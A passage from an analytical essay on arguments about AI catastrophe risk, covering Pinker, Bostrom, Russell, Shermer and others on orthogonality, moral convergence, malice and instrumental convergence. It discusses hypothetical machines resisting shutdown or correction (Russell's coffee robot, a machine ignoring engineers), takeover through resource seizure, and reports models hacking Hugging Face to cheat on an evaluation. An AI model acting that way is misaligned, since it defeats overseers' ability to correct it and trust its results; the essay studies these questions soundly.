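Pinker doesn't think that intelligence alone makes anyone moral. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he says that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions, and that the ability to reason "doesn't by itself give you moral goals". But he adds that it doesn't take much to get from one to the other. He had made the argument years before, and Gutting (2011) sets out its two conditions: I care about my own welfare, and I live among others who can affect it and with whom I can reason. The full argument is roughly this:

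1. An agent cares about what happens to it.
2. What happens to it depends on others, and it can reason with them.
3. So it will try to persuade them not to harm it.
4. Any reason it gives them is also a reason for it not to harm them, because logic doesn't distinguish between "me" and "you".
5. So it can't consistently ask for consideration and refuse to give any.

This argument explains rather well why the Golden Rule appears in so many religions. It is harder to apply to machines because it starts from an agent's concern for its own survival, and the no-drives claim, which Pinker also defends, denies that a machine will have this concern. Anyone who defends both claims needs to find another reason for the machine to care how people treat it. Russell's coffee robot has such a reason, since it can't deliver the coffee if people switch it off first.

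The second step is a bigger problem. A weak machine needs people's cooperation, but a machine that could overpower everyone would not have to persuade anybody, so the argument is weakest for the machines that people fear most.

Pinker gives a partial answer in Persuasion's *Why It Is Rational To Be Good*, an extract from his 2021 book *Rationality*. He accepts that self-interest and a social life aren't strictly part of reason, but says that real reasoners have both because they evolved, have fragile and hungry bodies, and must live in communities. The only exceptions he mentions are "disembodied rational angels", and a superintelligence that never evolved and runs on many computers is rather like them.

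The fourth step also depends on what kind of reason the agent gives. A shopkeeper who tells a robber "Don't shoot, the police are outside" is appealing to the robber's interests, not to an impartial principle. Logic commits the shopkeeper to accepting that he shouldn't shoot people when the police are outside. Similarly, a machine that says "Don't attack me, because I can retaliate" is committed to sparing those who can retaliate against it. And a machine that appeals to impartial principles might not mean what it says.

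A machine would find it harder to be insincere if others could inspect its goals. Bostrom points out that an agent may then have a reason to change its goals. If nobody will make a deal with it for fear of being cheated, it can make keeping its promises a final goal and let its partners verify the change. This seems more promising than conversation as a way for a self-interested machine to become decent. But the machine would make the change only while it needed partners, and it might choose other machines as partners.

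Finally, impartiality may not favor humans. If a machine made a hundred billion copies of itself, and each copy's interests mattered as much as a person's, an impartial judge would often side with the copies over the world's population of about eight billion people.

### Hume's argument and Bostrom's

The argument from moral truth applies even to a machine that needs no one, but it assumes that moral knowledge leads to moral action. The philosopher David Hume rejected that assumption in the eighteenth century. He thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. The belief that a bridge has collapsed makes a driver brake only because the driver wants to stay alive. Hume concluded that someone who would accept "the destruction of the whole world" to avoid a scratched finger has made no error of reasoning. If Hume was correct, a superintelligence could know every moral truth,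 but that knowledge would affect its actions only if it also wanted to do what was right.

Bostrom uses Hume to support the orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but he argues that the thesis would survive if Hume were wrong. Someone who wants to refute it by appealing to moral truth has to defend each of these steps:

1. A sufficiently intelligent machine will come to hold the true moral beliefs.
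2. Those beliefs will give it a motive to act well.
3. That motive will prevail over its other motives.

Hume denies the second step. Bostrom says the first could fail, because a machine might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs in question. The third could also fail, he says, because the machine might have some other, stronger desire. He also suggests that a machine could be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires. This suggestion is less convincing, since it is hard to see how anything could plan toward an end without something that functions as a desire.

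In *Orthogonality*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a more direct argument. A person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family may find the cubes pointless but will still work out how to make many of them. The same calculations could directly control the actions of another mind, one with no family to feed. That mind wouldn't stop when it realized that cubes are boring, because its actions don't depend on what is boring. They add that it "could ace a written exam on ethics" and go back to making cubes.

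### What the moral realist has to assume

A moral realist believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. To a realist, the cube maker is missing some of these truths. The realist would find it odd for a mind that has worked out physics, economics and human psychology, and is good at every other abstract subject, to fail at ethics. Aaronson has observed that, in the usual story, a machine with a paperclip goal masters human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never uses that knowledge to question its goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

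The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much it will hurt and has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and most people would probably agree. A realist can say that the cube maker is irrational too, because a fully rational mind would see that cubes are not worth making at the expense of everything else.

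Bostrom replies that Parfit's man need not be unintelligent. He could be an excellent planner, including when he schedules his operations for Tuesdays. Even if a *fully rational* agent must grasp moral truths and act on them, a machine could lack the part of rationality this requires and still be extremely good at predicting and planning, the abilities that would make it dangerous.

So the realist has to assume that anyone who fully understands a moral truth is motivated to act on it. Ordinary experience seems to count against this, since many people sincerely believe they should give more to charity but don't. Realists can answer that this is weakness of will, a human failing that a perfectly rational machine wouldn't share. But if being "perfectly rational" includes always doing what one ought to do, it isn't obvious that making a machine more intelligent makes it more rational in that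 sense.

The realist's case has four parts: there are moral truths, a superintelligence would find them, they would motivate it, and they would outweigh the goals it already had. Someone sympathetic to this case might give each part an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, which is high enough to matter but much too low to rely on.

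The last part is especially doubtful. Becoming more moral would mean making fewer cubes, so the cube maker might reject the change, as the dopamine machine would. Humans do revise their goals after reflection, so such revision is possible, but humans have many competing desires and are often unsure which they care about most.

A machine that passed all four tests might still be unsafe for people. The moral truth might be that a world full of happier beings should replace this one. Some realists would accept that result if it really were for the best, but few people who say that intelligence leads to morality seem to have it in mind.

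### Possible minds and likely ones

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It allows for a superintelligence that cares only about cubes, but whether engineers would ever produce one depends on how they train it. Similarly, the rules of chess allow a player to have nine queens, but this hardly ever happens, and someone would have to know how people play, not just the rules, to say how often.

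People on both sides of the debate sometimes forget this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* discusses a remark by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that high intelligence does very little to constrain an agent's possible final goals. Armstrong probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but the remark is easily taken to mean that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal. Nothing in Hume or the cube example supports this second reading, which would make good values very unlikely and disaster the natural expectation.

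Separately from the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claimed in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that the only preferences modern training instills especially easily are complex, weird and unintended ones. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both of these quite different predictions, and with the prediction that training on human culture usually produces decent values.

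Mitchell could therefore give up her claim that general intelligence *cannot* exist without values and keep a more modest one, that the methods likely to produce general intelligence will also produce values much like ours. Bostrom's paper is compatible with this modest claim. He says that people might predict a machine's motives from its inheritance. For example, a software copy of a human brain might keep the original person's motives, though he warns that the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. A language model also inherits something from people, though much less than a copied brain would, and experiments are needed to find out how much.

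*What is the orthogonality thesis?* lists two other critics, who attack the thesis itself. Nora Belrose argues that it is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on the interpretation. Steve Petersen argues that any statement of a goal leaves much unsettled, so an AI with complex goals has to interpret them. It also has to keep them continuous as it changes. In his view, an AI that understood its creators might come to regard them as earlier versions of itself and try to further their goals. This is an argument that intelligence leads to loyalty, which would not make the AI good if its creators were bad people.

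### The owner who gives an evil order

The difference between loyalty and goodness matters most when an AI's owner wants something terrible. Max Tegmark, a physicist who argued against LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto, told The Hub that AI could wipe people out even if it always obeyed. Some people commit mass shootings to kill as many strangers as they can. If one of them owned a superintelligent machine, he might tell it to kill as many people as possible.

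Suppose that the machine understands this order perfectly. It knows that the owner isn't joking and won't regret it in the morning. The weakest version of the misunderstanding objection, that a superintelligent machine will know what people mean, is then true, but it doesn't imply anything about what the machine will do. The stronger version, that the machine will therefore *do* what people mean, implies that it will obey, whereas the moral convergence claim implies that it will refuse. Anyone who holds both the stronger version and the moral convergence claim has to make an exception for cases like this one.

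The other positions also imply different answers to whether a machine would obey an order to kill. LeCun's subservient machine would presumably obey. His answer to bad actors is that good people will have more powerful AI because there are more of them and they have more money. A machine that had absorbed ordinary human values, as Mitchell expects, would refuse. Under Pinker's argument, the machine would have a reason to refuse only if it needed something from the people it would kill.

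Refusal is the better outcome in this case. But a machine that refuses orders it thinks are wrong will also refuse some that are right. If it decided that eating meat was a great evil, it might close the slaughterhouses and ignore orders to reopen them. If it thought it was saving lives, it might resist an engineer who tried to switch it off because of a serious fault. A machine with perfect moral judgment would not make these mistakes, but people would have no easy way to tell whether its judgment was perfect.

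Someone who holds the obedience view might reply that the machine should do what people in general want, not just what its owner wants, and that people in general don't want a massacre. That gives the right answer, but understanding alone doesn't produce it. However well the machine understands that the owner wants his victims dead and that they want to live, it still needs some reason to side with the victims.

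## The claim that catastrophe requires malice

A machine that carries out a mass murderer's order kills people because somebody wanted them dead. According to the malice claim, every AI catastrophe would have to resemble that one, in that someone or something would have to mean harm. People who say this may have any of three culprits in mind:

- a hostile machine, which hates people or wants to destroy them;
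- a hostile designer, who builds a machine to do harm;
- a hostile user, who does harm with a machine that other people built for something else.

A landmine has a hostile designer. When someone steals a truck and drives it into a crowd, the truck has a hostile user, although its manufacturer only wanted to sell trucks. The argument that machines can't hate anybody applies only to a third case, in which the machine itself is hostile. To refute the malice claim completely, a critic has to describe a catastrophe with no hostile designer, user or machine.

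### The demon and the vacuum cleaner

In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", as Marcus (2014) recalled in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet*. A demon intends harm, so sceptics who replied that machines would not be malevolent were responding to something a prominent person had said.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published such a reply the next month. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need both an intent to do something and an understanding of human goals, motivations and behavior. Existing machines had almost none of either. A Roomba circles over a dirty patch until the sound of dirt in its suction system dies down, but it doesn't know that houses or people exist. It treats a person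 in its path like any other obstacle. Brooks thought that malevolent AI was probably centuries away, and that with spectacular luck machines might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years.

That forecast now looks wrong, at least about understanding people. Brooks's point about malevolence holds up better, since nothing can be malevolent toward people without some idea of what people are. But a machine can *harm* people without any such idea. A Roomba that bumps into someone does no damage because it is small and slow. A robot harvester that could not tell a person from wheat would be dangerous because of that ignorance, even though it could not be malevolent.

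Brooks also argued that a successful malevolent AI would need to understand people well enough to outwit them, and would need hands or other tools to outdo them physically. This is the stronger part of his case, but it has little to do with malice, because an indifferent machine would need the same abilities if people were trying to stop it.

The philosopher John Searle stated the malice claim more explicitly in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Bensinger quotes in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). The argument runs roughly as follows:

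1. Superintelligent computers would set out to destroy people on their own only if they had a real motive.
2. Nothing has real motives unless it is conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So superintelligent computers will not set out to destroy people on their own.

Searle allowed that "a conscious mind" could easily program robots to kill every human they recognized. This badly weakens the argument that a machine needs real motives to be deadly, because in Searle's view those robots would have no beliefs, desires or motives. In his example a hostile designer gives the machine its deadly behavior, and LeCun similarly wrote in 2019 that threats to humanity's existence have to be explicitly designed. Neither explains why nobody could build such a machine by mistake.

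### Shermer and the *Bulletin*

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, gave four reasons to doubt warnings about AI in his March 2017 *Scientific American* column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. Two were that a catastrophe requires a long chain of events and that slow progress leaves time for safety checks. The other two, which concern motives, were that people project human psychology onto machines and that a computer could "want" to turn the world into paperclips only if it had emotions.

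The column also quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who lists the things that would all have to happen before superintelligent AI became a problem. One is that the AI starts to consume resources, "accidentally or maliciously". So the list doesn't require malice, even though Shermer used it to show how unlikely a catastrophe is.

Shermer drew the distinction more clearly that year in a longer *Skeptic* article, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*. It separates fears of malevolent machines that enslave or exterminate people from fears of amoral machines "inadvertently destroying us". Torres (2017) replied to this article, not to the column, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The reply, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, said that no serious AI expert was worried about an "evil" superintelligence. They were worried about one with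 goals that differ from ours. People who build a suburb destroy the ant colonies under it because they want houses and are much more powerful than ants, not because they hate them.

Torres complained that Shermer had mentioned the amoral machine but not dealt with it. Shermer did have an answer, borrowed from the science writer Michael Chorost, who argued that an AI without feelings could not want anything, let alone fight off human resistance. Torres replied that a bulldozer doesn't need feelings to wreak havoc in a city after someone wedges its throttle forward with a shoe. That is true, but the bulldozer doesn't fight off resistance, and anyone who can climb into the cab can stop it. Torres's other example, a heat-seeking missile, is better because the missile has no feelings but still changes course to follow its target.

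In a later *Skeptic* article, *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, Shermer told readers to forget the Hollywood version of the threat. He quoted Yudkowsky's line that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else. Shermer's answer, again from Chorost, was that an AI able to imagine covering the Earth with solar panels would know that doing so was morally wrong. Shermer had now moved from the malice claim to the moral convergence claim. The machine that could pass an ethics exam and go back to making cubes is a counterexample to the second claim.

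### Harm as a side effect

In a reply to Brooks and others, which Bensinger also quotes, Russell explained how indifference can do damage. He argued that if a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those variables.

For example, a machine might divide 100 units of river water a day between a power station and the riverbed. Its engineers reward it only for generating electricity, and each extra unit sent through the station generates more. The machine therefore sends all 100 units to the station, the river dries up, and the fish die. This can happen without any malice toward the fish, because the two uses compete for the same water and the objective counts only electricity.

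Russell says only that this happens "often." An omission becomes dangerous when the machine can get more of what it is maximizing by sacrificing the omitted thing. The color of the power station's walls is also missing from the objective, but the machine won't paint them an extreme color, because that wouldn't generate any electricity. And if the engineers had asked for only the electricity that 60 units of water can generate, the machine would have had no reason to take the other 40.

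An AI could kill people without malice by taking away the land, energy and breathable air they need. In a passage that Shermer quotes, Bostrom imagines an AI covering the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors and cooling towers, perhaps within days or weeks. In this scenario, people die because they lose their habitat.

The comparison with ants doesn't show how indifference could kill everyone, however. Builders have killed an enormous number of ants without wiping them out, because nobody has built on all the land where ants live. To kill everyone, an indifferent machine would have to use nearly all of what people need, and keep going while they tried to stop it. Russell's coffee robot shows how a machine could have a reason to keep going without any hostility. So indifference alone can explain a flooded town, but explaining human extinction usually also requires instrumental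 convergence. A good reason to think that machines will let people switch them off is therefore also a good reason to doubt that indifference would kill everyone.

A defender of the malice claim might object that a machine that kills people to stop them from interfering does have hostile intent. A burglar who shoots a guard on the way to the safe may have nothing against the guard, but a court will still convict the burglar of murder. If "malice" includes harming people as a means to something else, the malice claim is much harder to refute. It is also much less comforting, because even a machine that neither hated people nor had their deaths as its goal could form the intent to harm them whenever they got in the way.

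### From possible to likely

The claim that catastrophe requires malice covers every possible catastrophe, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, and the indifference reply provides one. Smaller harms have already happened without hostility. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*.

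The reply doesn't prove that a catastrophe of this kind is likely. That depends on how often engineers leave out something important, how far the machine pursues its goal, and whether people notice in time. Torres argues that an AI whose values are 90% right may not be good enough, just as dialing nine of the ten digits in a phone number correctly won't reach someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. But a stew missing one of its ten ingredients is usually still good enough to eat. Whether human values are more like the number or the stew depends on the particular machine and the particular mistake, so the ant analogy doesn't settle the question.

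Shermer's argument that catastrophe requires a long chain of events also survives. Winfield lists five conditions: people build AI equal to humans, it comes to understand fully how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts consuming resources, and people fail to pull the plug. If each condition had a 50% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of all five would be about 3%. At 90% each, it would be about 59%. The number of conditions therefore shows little about the risk until someone estimates the probability of each, and replacing a malicious machine with an indifferent one changes only some of those estimates.

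In *Domination*, the writer and programmer Matthew Butterick goes further than the reply allows. He says that a catastrophe from misaligned goals is "much more likely" than one from a malignant AI, because it takes only a simple human error, an incomplete description of the problem. The comparison is reasonable, but a catastrophe from misaligned goals could be much more likely than one from a malignant AI and still be unlikely.

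### Robots with red laser eyes

Few specialists worry about evil machines, but sceptics keep arguing against the idea, partly because other people keep raising it. Brooks's essay describes *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot* as films in which a computer decides that humans can't be trusted to run things and starts murdering them. At a hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and told his colleagues that they had just seen "the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

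Sceptics also tend to hear hostility in warnings that include other dangers. In *Apocalyptomania*, Howard sums up the fears of Musk and others as the idea that very intelligent machines will treat people as pets, decide that they are expendable, or exterminate them as a threat. Only extermination sounds much like the work of a film villain, and a machine could consider people expendable without disliking them. Still, hostile machines aren't purely fictional, since some language models have produced text hostile to humans after narrow training on bad behavior.

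The best-known dismissal in American politics comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California with a master's degree in AI. Obernolte (2023), in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, blamed films, sensational news and "our own worst imaginations" for the picture of evil robots taking over the world. At a later Ripon Society dinner, according to the society's account, *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the dangers of AI did not include "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes". He said that the use of personal data to influence people's behavior kept him up at night, and he also worried about disinformation and about AI making people who "do not mean well" more productive. In February 2026, as Urbach (2026) reported in *Obernolte*, he said that the fears about malicious actors were, taken together, "probably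 just as consequential" as the robots.

So Obernolte was dismissing hostile machines, not hostile users. He also wrote in an article for *Ripon Forum* that AI systems "can still only do what we tell them to do". That doesn't support the malice claim, because people sometimes tell machines to do things they don't really want. The machine at the power station did exactly what its engineers told it to do. In the legend, the god also did exactly what King Midas asked when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

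Obernolte dismissed the robots but still takes the risks of AI seriously. In July 2026, his office announced a bill to regulate the most advanced models (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He said it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk".

### People who mean harm

Hostile users need separate treatment because most of the reassurances about machines don't apply to them. A machine that understands an evil request may carry it out, so the claim that AI will be too smart to misunderstand us offers no reassurance about misuse. If a man asks for help making a virus deadlier, an AI that takes his badly worded request literally might give him a useless answer, while one that understands his purpose can supply the steps he forgot to ask about. Better understanding therefore makes him more dangerous unless something makes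 the machine refuse.

The no-drives claim isn't reassuring either, because a tool with no desires will work for whoever uses it. Shermer writes that if terrorists programmed destructive emotions into an AI, it would be "a human nature problem, not a computer nature issue". He may be right about who is to blame, but that doesn't make the attack less likely or less deadly.

The defenses are partly different too. Developers have to find and correct the mistake if a machine has the wrong goal, but if a user does, they can train the machine to refuse, check who is using it, and keep thieves from copying it. Governments can also step in. Representative Ted Lieu describes a US Commerce Department export-control order of June 12, 2026, that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. The government had concluded that the models' guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity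 incidents. Better guardrails might stop a criminal from using such a model to attack a power grid, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a machine from damaging the grid while carrying out a legitimate task.

Some disasters would involve both kinds of failure. A blackmailer might release an AI hacking program to extort money from three companies, and the program might shut down hospitals in countries he had never thought about because doing so would bring in more money. He would have intended to harm the companies but not the hospitals. The police could have prevented the disaster by arresting him, and he could have prevented it by giving the program a narrower goal.

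## Several claims in one argument: Pinker, Brooks and Russell

Sceptics usually make more than one of these claims. Steven Pinker made several within a few paragraphs of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage that became the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. He repeated much of that passage almost word for word in a 2019 essay for the collection *Possible Minds* and added an argument about safety.

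Both texts respond to two stories about AI. In the takeover story, a machine cleverer than people decides to rule them. In the misdirected-goal story, a machine pursues a goal people gave it and ruins other things they care about, as the dam controller does when it floods the town.

### Pinker's claims in 2018 and 2019

| What Pinker argues | Which claim it is |
|---|---|
| Intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and the goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" | The orthogonality thesis |
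| Humans like to dominate because they evolved by competing, and a designed machine need not | No-drives claim |
| Intelligence is a set of gadgets for particular problems, so no machine will be all-knowing or all-powerful | A claim about capability, which denies step 1 |
| Without human help, a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat" | A claim about capability, which denies step 5 |
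| The way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "Don't build one" | Designer-competence claim |
| People able to build such an AI would not give it control of everything without testing it | Designer-competence claim |
| An AI able to rewire brains would not make "elementary blunders of misunderstanding" | Misunderstanding objection |
| Choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence" | Unclear, as discussed below |
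| Modern societies have a strong culture of safety (2019 only) | Designer-competence claim |

Pinker argues against the takeover story with two good images. Jets fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that jets will swoop down and seize our cattle. A designed AI could "just as easily" think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who cleverly barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Bostrom already accepts that intelligence doesn't make a machine a conqueror, but if goals are independent of intelligence, it doesn't make a machine an altruistic shmoo either. To predict what a machine will do, we need to know which goal it will have and whether that goal gives it a reason to seek power.

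Pinker (2015) came close to this last question in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. He asked whether an intelligent system would deliberately disable its safeguards, replied, "Why would it want to?" and went on to discuss despots and testosterone. Russell's coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch even though it has no ambition or testosterone.

### Can goals be separate from intelligence and also part of it?

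Pinker answers the misdirected-goal story by arguing that intelligence consists of the ability to weigh conflicting goals, so engineers couldn't build an intelligent machine and forget to include that ability. This seems to contradict his claim, made about the takeover story, that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If they are, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could be extremely intelligent. But if a machine must balance several goals to count as intelligent, then its goals aren't extraneous, and the paperclip machine wouldn't be intelligent.

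Pinker is consistent on a more charitable reading, in which engineers supply the goals, usually many of them, and intelligence is the skill of satisfying them together. A very intelligent machine with several goals will then find the best compromise between them.

But the best compromise depends on how much weight each goal gets. Suppose engineers give the dam controller the goals of keeping the water near a set level and keeping houses dry. The controller loses 10 points for every meter the water rises above that level. During a storm, it can open the gates, which holds the water at the set level but floods 200 houses. It can also keep them shut, which lets the water rise 2 meters but floods no houses.

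- If each flooded house costs 1 point, opening the gates costs 200 points and keeping them shut costs 20, so the controller keeps them shut.
- If each flooded house costs 0.05 points, opening the gates costs 10 points and keeping them shut still costs 20, so the controller opens them.

The controller weighs its goals perfectly in both cases. Whether the houses flood depends on the number the engineers chose. A more intelligent controller might learn how much people care about their homes, but that would not correct the number.

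The charitable reading therefore doesn't prove that engineers will list everything important, that they will give each item the right weight, or that the finished machine will pursue the goals on the list. By Pinker's own account, intelligence can't guarantee any of these, because they concern goals.

Pinker adds that interpreting what a speaker intends is also part of intelligence. He writes that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Grab the waiter" by hefting the maître d' over its head. He is right, and language models have made his point look stronger since 2018. But this is the misunderstanding objection, which doesn't apply to a machine that knows exactly what the speaker meant and has some other goal.

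### The bee and the iPhone

Pinker and Russell argued about this in June 2020, on the Future of Life Institute podcast where Pinker made his remarks about impartiality. Pinker again divided the frightening scenarios into two kinds, which he called a "will to power" and "collateral damage".

This time he took up instrumental convergence, which he described as the argument that an intelligent system must maximize its own survival "at all costs", since it can't achieve a goal if it doesn't exist. He called this fallacious and gave two counterexamples. An iPhone does nothing to stop its owner from dropping it into a toilet. A bee dies when it stings, because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony and not itself.

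The iPhone is a weak counterexample to instrumental convergence, which is about systems that can work out what would stop them from reaching a goal. An iPhone has no concept of a toilet, and it isn't pursuing a goal that falling into one would interrupt.

The bee is a more interesting example because its behavior does serve an end. It shows that something with a goal need not always preserve itself. But an agent that values survival only as a means should give it up whenever dying serves the goal better, as the bee does. The example is also awkward for Pinker, because a bee will attack a beekeeper who reaches into the hive, defending the colony even though the attack will kill it. A machine without any survival instinct could resist people for a similar reason.

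Russell said that he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed the problem was a will to dominate, and he called Pinker's version a straw man. He didn't discuss the bee or the phone, but he cited Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued that a powerful optimizer with any finite list of goals would try to acquire computing power and other resources. That is a proper reply to the no-drives claim. The straw man charge is less fair, since Pinker had just described instrumental convergence as a separate argument and tried to answer it.

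Pinker in turn misread two of Russell's analogies. Russell was using them to answer Pinker's earlier doubt that "superintelligence" means anything. He pointed out that chimpanzees can beat humans at some memory tasks but have little chance against them overall. He also compared a general facing an AI to the Iraqi army in the first Gulf War, which couldn't respond as fast as the American side made decisions. Pinker objected that both analogies assume that smarter systems will compete with us. Russell's answer doesn't need that assumption, because a machine could be better than people at every kind of decision and have no goal of competing with them.

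### What counts as intelligent

When Pinker and Russell discussed collateral damage, Pinker said the stories are self-refuting because they describe an "intelligent" machine that pursues one goal regardless of everything else. Russell suggested dropping the word "intelligent". He thought Pinker was using it to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish. If so, intelligent machines are safe by definition, but somebody still has to work out how to build one. Russell preferred to talk about a "superoptimizer", a machine that is extremely good at achieving whatever objective people give it.

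Pinker agreed that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but insisted that it would be "self-evidently unintelligent". This concedes most of what the paperclip story requires, because a machine that could outwit everyone on Earth and turn them into paperclips would be dangerous whether or not we called it stupid.

However, Russell's description of Pinker's view wasn't quite accurate. Under Pinker's definition, an intelligent machine must balance several goals, but the goals don't have to be good. A mafia boss who skillfully balances profit, family, reputation and staying out of prison would count as intelligent. Even if everyone adopted that definition, it wouldn't make intelligent machines safe.

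### One goal or many

Pinker's best evidence that engineers don't design machines for a single goal is the car. Nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible. Cars also have brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

Russell called the difference between one goal and many "a complete red herring". He said that researchers have studied decisions with several goals for more than fifty years, and that Uber's software already weighs several when it plans a trip to the airport. A machine with many goals has to choose between futures that satisfy each goal to a different degree. If its choices are consistent, they amount to a single ranking of futures from best to worst. The dam controller with two goals, for example, adds up its penalties to give every possible outcome one score.

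Russell argued that what matters, then, is whether the machine's ranking matches the one people would give. He thought it never would, because people always leave things out of the objective. An objective with a thousand terms might need another million. For example, no list of human values mentions the color of the sky, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine made it orange with pink stripes.

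As with the power station's walls, a machine would change the sky's color only if that helped with something on its list. But a machine that cooled the planet with reflective dust could easily make the sky paler.

This answers Pinker's suggestion that several goals would remove the danger. Pinker replied that the scare stories all involve a single goal, which is roughly true, but Russell's argument applies to any number of goals. Russell did acknowledge that adding more to the objective can reduce the risk, and the comparison with a car is useful here, since brakes make a car much safer. Neither man had evidence about how much danger would remain once engineers had listed the thousand things that matter most.

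The history of Pinker's own example partly supports each of them. Cars had filled American roads for decades before manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters as standard in the 1970s. Engineers did end up designing for many goals, as Pinker says, but the early ones left out an important goal, clean air, and people breathed the exhaust in the meantime.

Russell wanted to replace the fixed objective altogether. In his proposal, the machine is designed to be uncertain about how people rank possible futures, and this uncertainty changes how it behaves. He admitted that the design has problems, including that the machine might satisfy people's preferences by changing them. Unlike Pinker, who treats acting on what people mean as part of being intelligent, Russell treats it as something that engineers have to design.

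### Would competent engineers make such a mistake?

Pinker also relied heavily on the designer-competence claim. In his opening remarks on existential risk, he said it was "self-evidently moronic" to give a machine one vague goal and control of the whole planet's infrastructure without testing it first, and that engineers didn't need anyone to warn them against it. In 2015 he had called it bizarre to think that roboticists wouldn't build in safeguards with the same common sense that went into food processors and table saws. He also likes to quote Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges.

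The 2019 essay gives this claim its best support. Pinker writes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed regulations and designs. He complains that people who predict disaster write as if none of this had happened, and as if engineers will suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines.

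The statistics are good evidence that societies learn from accidents, but weaker evidence that designers foresee them, because much of the improvement came after people had died and someone had counted the deaths. Learning from accidents will work for AI as long as the early ones are small enough to allow it.

Pinker also has a poor record of predicting what AI developers would do. In 2015 he thought there would probably never be enough economic motivation to build machines that match the human mind. In 2018 he wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, although DeepMind and OpenAI were already working toward it. He could still be right that companies will build it carefully, but both mistakes made the danger look smaller.

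Russell's main reply about testing was the example of Intel's Pentium chip. Intel tested the chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still sold it with an error that produced some wrong answers. (Russell said the error was in multiplication, but the 1994 bug was in division.) He said a mathematical proof of correctness would have found the error. He also argued that an AI would be much harder to test than a chip, because engineers would have to check how the machine and the world affect each other. For a machine more powerful than the human race, they would almost have to simulate the whole world.

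The example shows that competent people can test something thoroughly and still miss a serious mistake. Intel replaced the chips, however, so it isn't evidence that such mistakes lead to catastrophe. Pinker could fairly say that engineering is supposed to work this way, with mistakes corrected after they are found.

Both men also used Chernobyl as an example. Russell thought the disaster showed what happens when officials keep insisting that nothing bad is happening. He expected Pinker's side to blame Soviet corruption, so he added Fukushima, because nobody could call the Japanese nuclear industry unsophisticated or unconcerned with safety. Pinker blamed Chernobyl on "Soviet bungling" and thought the overreaction did more harm than the accident, since countries that gave up nuclear power went on burning fossil fuels. He may be right, but how people should respond to an accident has no bearing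 on Russell's argument that experts don't always prevent one. Chernobyl also makes testing look less reassuring, because the reactor exploded during a safety test.

Russell also retold the 2019 Facebook exchange, but he now credited LeCun with saying that click-through had been "the incorrect objective", which Russell himself had said in the thread. He then applied an idea from the inventor Danny Hillis to the fossil fuel industry. If we think of a company as an algorithm that maximizes profit, he argued, the industry pursued a badly designed objective for a century and outwitted everyone who objected. Pinker offered what he called a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage fossil fuels do. But this is close to Russell's point in an economist's words, because a company's objective leaves out damage that nobody has to pay for.

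Eight months before the podcast, Russell had replied to the argument from safety culture in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent it. So Pinker can't use the culture of safety as a reason to ignore people who point out possible failures. This is a strong reply, but Russell overstated Pinker's argument. He wrote that Pinker had argued that safety culture would eliminate "all serious risks from AI", and Pinker's 2019 essay doesn't go that far.

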